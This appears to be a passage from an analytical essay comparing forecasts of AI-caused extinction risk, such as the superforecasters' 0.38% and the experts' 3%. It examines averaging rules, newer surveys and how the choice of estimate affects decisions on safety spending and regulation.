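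People who forecast AI progress well may have the opposite weakness. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. His technical predictions mostly held up, including those about chatbots writing notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024. His predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Whether AI causes extinction depends on how capable it becomes and on how governments and companies respond, so a good record on only one of these is not enough to vouch for an extinction estimate.

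AI forecasters make one missing test affordable. Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% takes about 1,080 independent questions about events less likely than that. At FutureSearch's price, an AI could answer them all for about $8,600, without fatigue. It would be harder to find that many independent questions and wait for them to resolve. AIRO always uses the highest-scoring models, so it might have replaced the tested models by the time the results came in.

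## Combining the two estimates

None of the tests available before 2030 will settle whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth, but governments, foundations and AI companies have to decide now how much to spend on safety and which kinds of AI development to restrict. They can defer to the superforecasters, average the two estimates, keep both and check whether they lead to different decisions, or use neither.

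### Deferring to the superforecasters

Deferring to the superforecasters means planning as if the risk were 0.38%. That makes sense for someone who thinks the experts' estimate contains no information, but few defenders of the superforecasters go that far. Clancy, who prefers the superforecasters' figures, still gives the experts a one-in-four chance of being right. Those odds imply an overall risk of 1.04%, so deferring would ignore most of the risk he believes in. The experts' estimate contributes 0.75 percentage points of that total, and the superforecasters' contributes 0.29.

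Even 0.38% is a large risk by ordinary standards. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

### Two ways of averaging

The plain weighted average is 1.69% with equal weights. As in the earlier calculation, it falls below 1% only when the weight on the superforecasters exceeds about 76%.

The other common rule is the weighted geometric mean of odds, the method Lifland used to combine the answers of Samotsvety's members. A probability of 0.38% is odds of about 0.00381, and 3% is odds of about 0.0309. The rule is

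combined odds = 0.00381^w × 0.0309^(1 − w)

With equal weights, the combined odds are 0.0109, a probability of 1.07%. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 0.0101, so the result falls below 1% when

w > ln(0.0309 ÷ 0.0101) ÷ ln(0.0309 ÷ 0.00381) ≈ 53%

The table adds the estimates from the later collaboration between sceptics and concerned participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' estimate was 0.12% and the concerned participants' was 20%.

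| Estimates | Plain average, equal weights | Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | Weight on the low estimate needed for a result below 1%: plain | The same: geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% | 1.69% | 1.07% | 76% | 53% |
| 0.12% and 20% | 10.06% | 1.70% | 96% | 60% |

(The second pair concerns existential catastrophe, a slightly wider event than extinction.)

The rules differ because the plain average depends on differences in percentage points, while the geometric mean depends on ratios. Suppose the superforecasters had said one in a million instead of 0.38%. With equal weights, the plain average would fall only from 1.69% to 1.50%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.07% to about 0.018%. If they had said exactly zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, whatever the experts thought.

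The plain average is right for someone who thinks one of the two groups has the correct probability but doesn't know which. Each group's weight is then the chance that it is correct, and the laws of probability require the plain average. Clancy's 75% is a weight of this kind. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks the two estimates are imperfect measurements of the same risk, each as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by that factor. Its weights describe how precise each measurement is, so Clancy's 75% can't simply be inserted to get 0.64%.

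In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. He argued that "means are misleading" when the inputs range over several orders of magnitude, because a few high values dominate the result. He preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In the discussion, a reader objected that the essay greatly exaggerated how confident anyone should be in the geometric mean. Bates replied that there were relatively sound reasons to use it as the default, but also a reasonable argument for simple means.

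His point helps separate two meanings of the ceiling claim. It could mean that the risk is probably below 1%, or that one's own probability of extinction is below 1%. Clancy's weights support the first meaning, since they give a 75% chance that the superforecasters' 0.38% is correct, but they put Clancy's own probability at 1.04%. A government weighing expected deaths needs the 1.04% figure, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. That figure implies about 83 million expected deaths, compared with about 51 million at the geometric mean's 0.64%.

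A defender of the ceiling claim therefore has a reason to prefer the geometric mean, which stays below 1% with only a little more than half the weight on the superforecasters. But the geometric mean changes a lot depending on whether a small estimate is 0.38% or one in a million, and scores on ordinary questions give no evidence that anyone can judge probabilities that finely below 1%. The plain average is much less sensitive to such errors. Without better evidence of skill at low probabilities, it is the safer rule, and on the 2022 numbers it doesn't support the ceiling.

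### What newer surveys change

The 2022 figures are now four years old, and later surveys mostly ask about different events:

| Group and date | Event caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Population below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Population below 5,000 by 2100 | 3% |
| FRI panel, superforecasters, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 2.4% |
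| FRI panel, experts, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity killed, by 2100 | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |

The 2026 superforecaster figure comes from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article about FRI's panel. It is barely higher than the 2.13% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for nearly the same event. The experts' median has dropped from 12% to 5%, so the gap between the groups has shrunk from a factor of 5.6 to 2.1. Some of the narrowing may come from a change in who was surveyed, because FRI's panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 has risen from 0.01% to 0.1%.

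The panel's figures make the ceiling claim easier to support. If extinction makes up the same share of each group's catastrophe risk as in the XPT, the panel's medians imply extinction risks of about 0.43% and 1.25%, and their weighted arithmetic average falls below 1% with only about 30% of the weight on the superforecasters. However, both groups roughly doubled their estimates when FRI asked them to assume rapid AI progress. Doubling the implied extinction risks gives about 0.86% and 2.5%, and keeping the average below 1% then takes about 91% of the weight on the superforecasters. The ceiling claim therefore depends at least as much on how fast AI improves as on which group to trust.

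AI researchers' estimates are higher. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the December 2024 round. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026, in Hungarian). Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean is nearly double the median because a minority gave very high answers, so the choice of average matters when combining answers within a group as well as between groups.

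These researchers answered a broader question, which counts a world where people survive without any power over their future and has no time limit, so a disaster in the year 2300 also counts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that someone who sees a 5% chance within 100 years must see at least a 5% chance for all time. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 10% and 0.38% the wording explains. The survey also drew replies from only about 10% of the 19,874 addresses AI Impacts emailed, and its researchers think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

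People often repeat the number without keeping the question's wording. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports a comment by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. He said the median researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people go on developing it. The question researchers were asked covered disempowerment as well as death, and it didn't include the condition about further development.

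Treating these surveys as independent evidence for a high estimate would also count some opinions twice. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Such models learn from text that includes the surveys and the debate around them, so their 10% only weakly confirms the researchers' 10%.

Who is asked can affect the estimate more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk a version of the question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the 2023 researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, which may explain some of the gap, but the wording and date also differed. In October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, over four in ten of 103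 AI researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century.

### Decisions that turn on the number

Clancy's study of science funding is the clearest case where choosing between the experts and the superforecasters changes a conclusion. In the pandemic forecasts it uses, the two groups disagree more about more severe events. The experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 10.25%, which is 2.6 times the superforecasters' 4%. The annual death rate that Clancy derived from the experts' forecasts was about 20 times the rate from the superforecasters', and the annual extinction risk was about 140 times as high.

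In Clancy's model, faster science is still worthwhile unless new dangers kill about an additional 0.15% of the population each year, and he argues that both groups' forecasts are well below that. Extinction changes the answer because it also destroys the future. With the experts' figures, one version of the model breaks even when the future is worth 100 years of present welfare. If this break-even value is inversely proportional to the risk, it is roughly 14,000 years with the superforecasters' figures.

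Averaging the groups puts the break-even point somewhere between, but the two rules disagree by a factor of ten:

| Estimate of annual extinction risk | Risk, as a multiple of the superforecasters' | Approximate break-even value of the future, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters only | 1 | 14,000 |
| Geometric mean, 75% on superforecasters | 3.4 | 4,100 |
| Plain average, 75% on superforecasters | 36 | 390 |
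| Experts only | 140 | 100 |

Clancy didn't calculate the two middle rows, which apply his 3-in-4 confidence to the 140-fold gap. With the same trust in the superforecasters, someone who thinks the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare would speed up science if they combined the estimates with a geometric mean, but hold back if they used a plain average.

Many decisions are less sensitive to the choice of estimate. In a September 2026 post, the commentator Richard Hanania asked what a non-expert should do when a quarter of AI researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. One reader answered that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar responses, since in either case the aim should be to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. The ratio between 2% and 17% is almost the same as the ratio between 0.38% and 3%, so the argument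 ought to apply to those estimates too.

Cheap measures can be justified on either estimate. A safety programme that cut the risk of AI extinction by a tenth would be worth about $6.7 trillion at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and about $53 trillion at the experts' estimate of 3%. These figures value each death avoided at $2.2 million, the rate behind AIRO's damage thresholds, and ignore future generations and any discount for delay. Either value is far more than $100 billion, so a programme with that cost would be justified on both estimates. The choice of estimate matters only for programmes that cost between $6.7 trillion and $53 trillion, or for restrictions that give up benefits on that scale.

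Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to avoid extinction after AI takes over the main economic decisions. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal even if the risk were low, and might choose not to build such AI at all if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. The result reverses only if the benefits of ever greater wealth have no upper limit, because a rich enough future can then make up for any chance of losing everything. Even then, the planner would pay heavily for safety.

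But the model assumes that the money reduces the risk. The case for not building the technology is also much more sensitive to the probability than the case for research. If safe AI would add 1% to the value of everything extinction would destroy, building it is worthwhile when the risk is below about 0.99%. A planner with Clancy's weights would build it based on the geometric mean of 0.64% but not based on the plain average of 1.04%. The ceiling claim matters most to someone facing this kind of choice.

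### Keeping the range or setting the numbers aside

Karger's advice to try a decision with both numbers works well for the safety programme but badly for the planner, who gets a different answer from each number and no guidance on which to follow. A wider range makes this problem worse. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that data can inform estimates of existential risk but are mostly unreliable in the range that matters. An estimate based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably put the chance of extinction very low, but current systems caused those deaths, and people worry about future ones.

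Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They accept that researchers may study such forecasts and that companies may use them for private decisions. But a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, they argue, and shouldn't base it on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, the people and companies who lose by it can ask why the risk is 3% and not 0.03%, and no official can answer. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

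A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that first published the essay, replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restrictive policies are likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that. The reader wanted policies that would work whether the risk is high or negligible.

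Hickman makes the same complaint more sharply. Anyone who says that restrictions would raise the risk should say by how much, and anyone who says that a policy suits "a range" of estimates should say which range. People who avoid numbers still act on implicit ones, which others can't check. She argues for publishing forecasts partly for the sake of accountability. If the pace of AI progress repeatedly surprises someone, we have a reason to distrust them when they call AI hype, but we can know they were surprised only if they wrote their expectations down. The XPT supports her argument, since it recorded that its superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that all happened.

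Hickman's argument shows why people should publish forecasts about AI that will soon resolve. It gives less reason to publish a probability of extinction by 2100, because nobody can hold a forecaster to it. Hickman partly concedes this when she writes that the details of these distributions matter less to policymakers than the early signs of catastrophe and the level of risk they will accept.

The advice to keep the range and the advice to set the numbers aside both support cheap measures such as research, testing and incident reporting, which are worth having whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. The disagreement is about expensive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI, while Growiec and Prettner's planner would forgo the technology rather than accept a risk that stays above zero. Neither position comes from the XPT's numbers, and AI researchers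 don't draw a single policy from their own estimates. Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, 34% said a faster pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said a slower pace and 29% the current pace, though 72% wanted more safety research.

### Forecasts that already count on safeguards

Even a reader who accepts 0.38% can't conclude that safeguards are unnecessary. The XPT asked for the overall probability of extinction, so a forecaster who expects governments and companies to respond to danger will already have lowered the number. Hickman lists possible government intervention as one reason people's estimates differ so much. A commenter on Hanania's post called it invalid to infer from forecasters' low concern that AI needs no regulation.

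Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the world adopts good safeguards, that the risk with them is 0.1%, and that the risk without them is 2.9%. The overall forecast is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2.9% = 0.38%

A government that cancelled the safeguards because of this figure would face a 2.9% risk, almost exactly the AI experts' median. The superforecaster's forecast would have been right, but the government would have misused it.

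The XPT results don't show how many superforecasters reasoned this way, but some sceptics in the later collaboration cited people's ability to control AI as a reason for their low estimates. The same problem affects high estimates. An expert who estimates 3% may expect governments to do little, and would give a lower number if governments promised to do more.

Asking forecasters for two probabilities of extinction, one if a major government restricts the release of an AI model and one if none does, would fix this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in its 2026 survey how likely such a restriction is. A government could compare the two extinction estimates to see how much difference forecasters expect its decision to make. The superforecasters and the experts might disagree less about how dangerous AI is than about how well people will respond to it.
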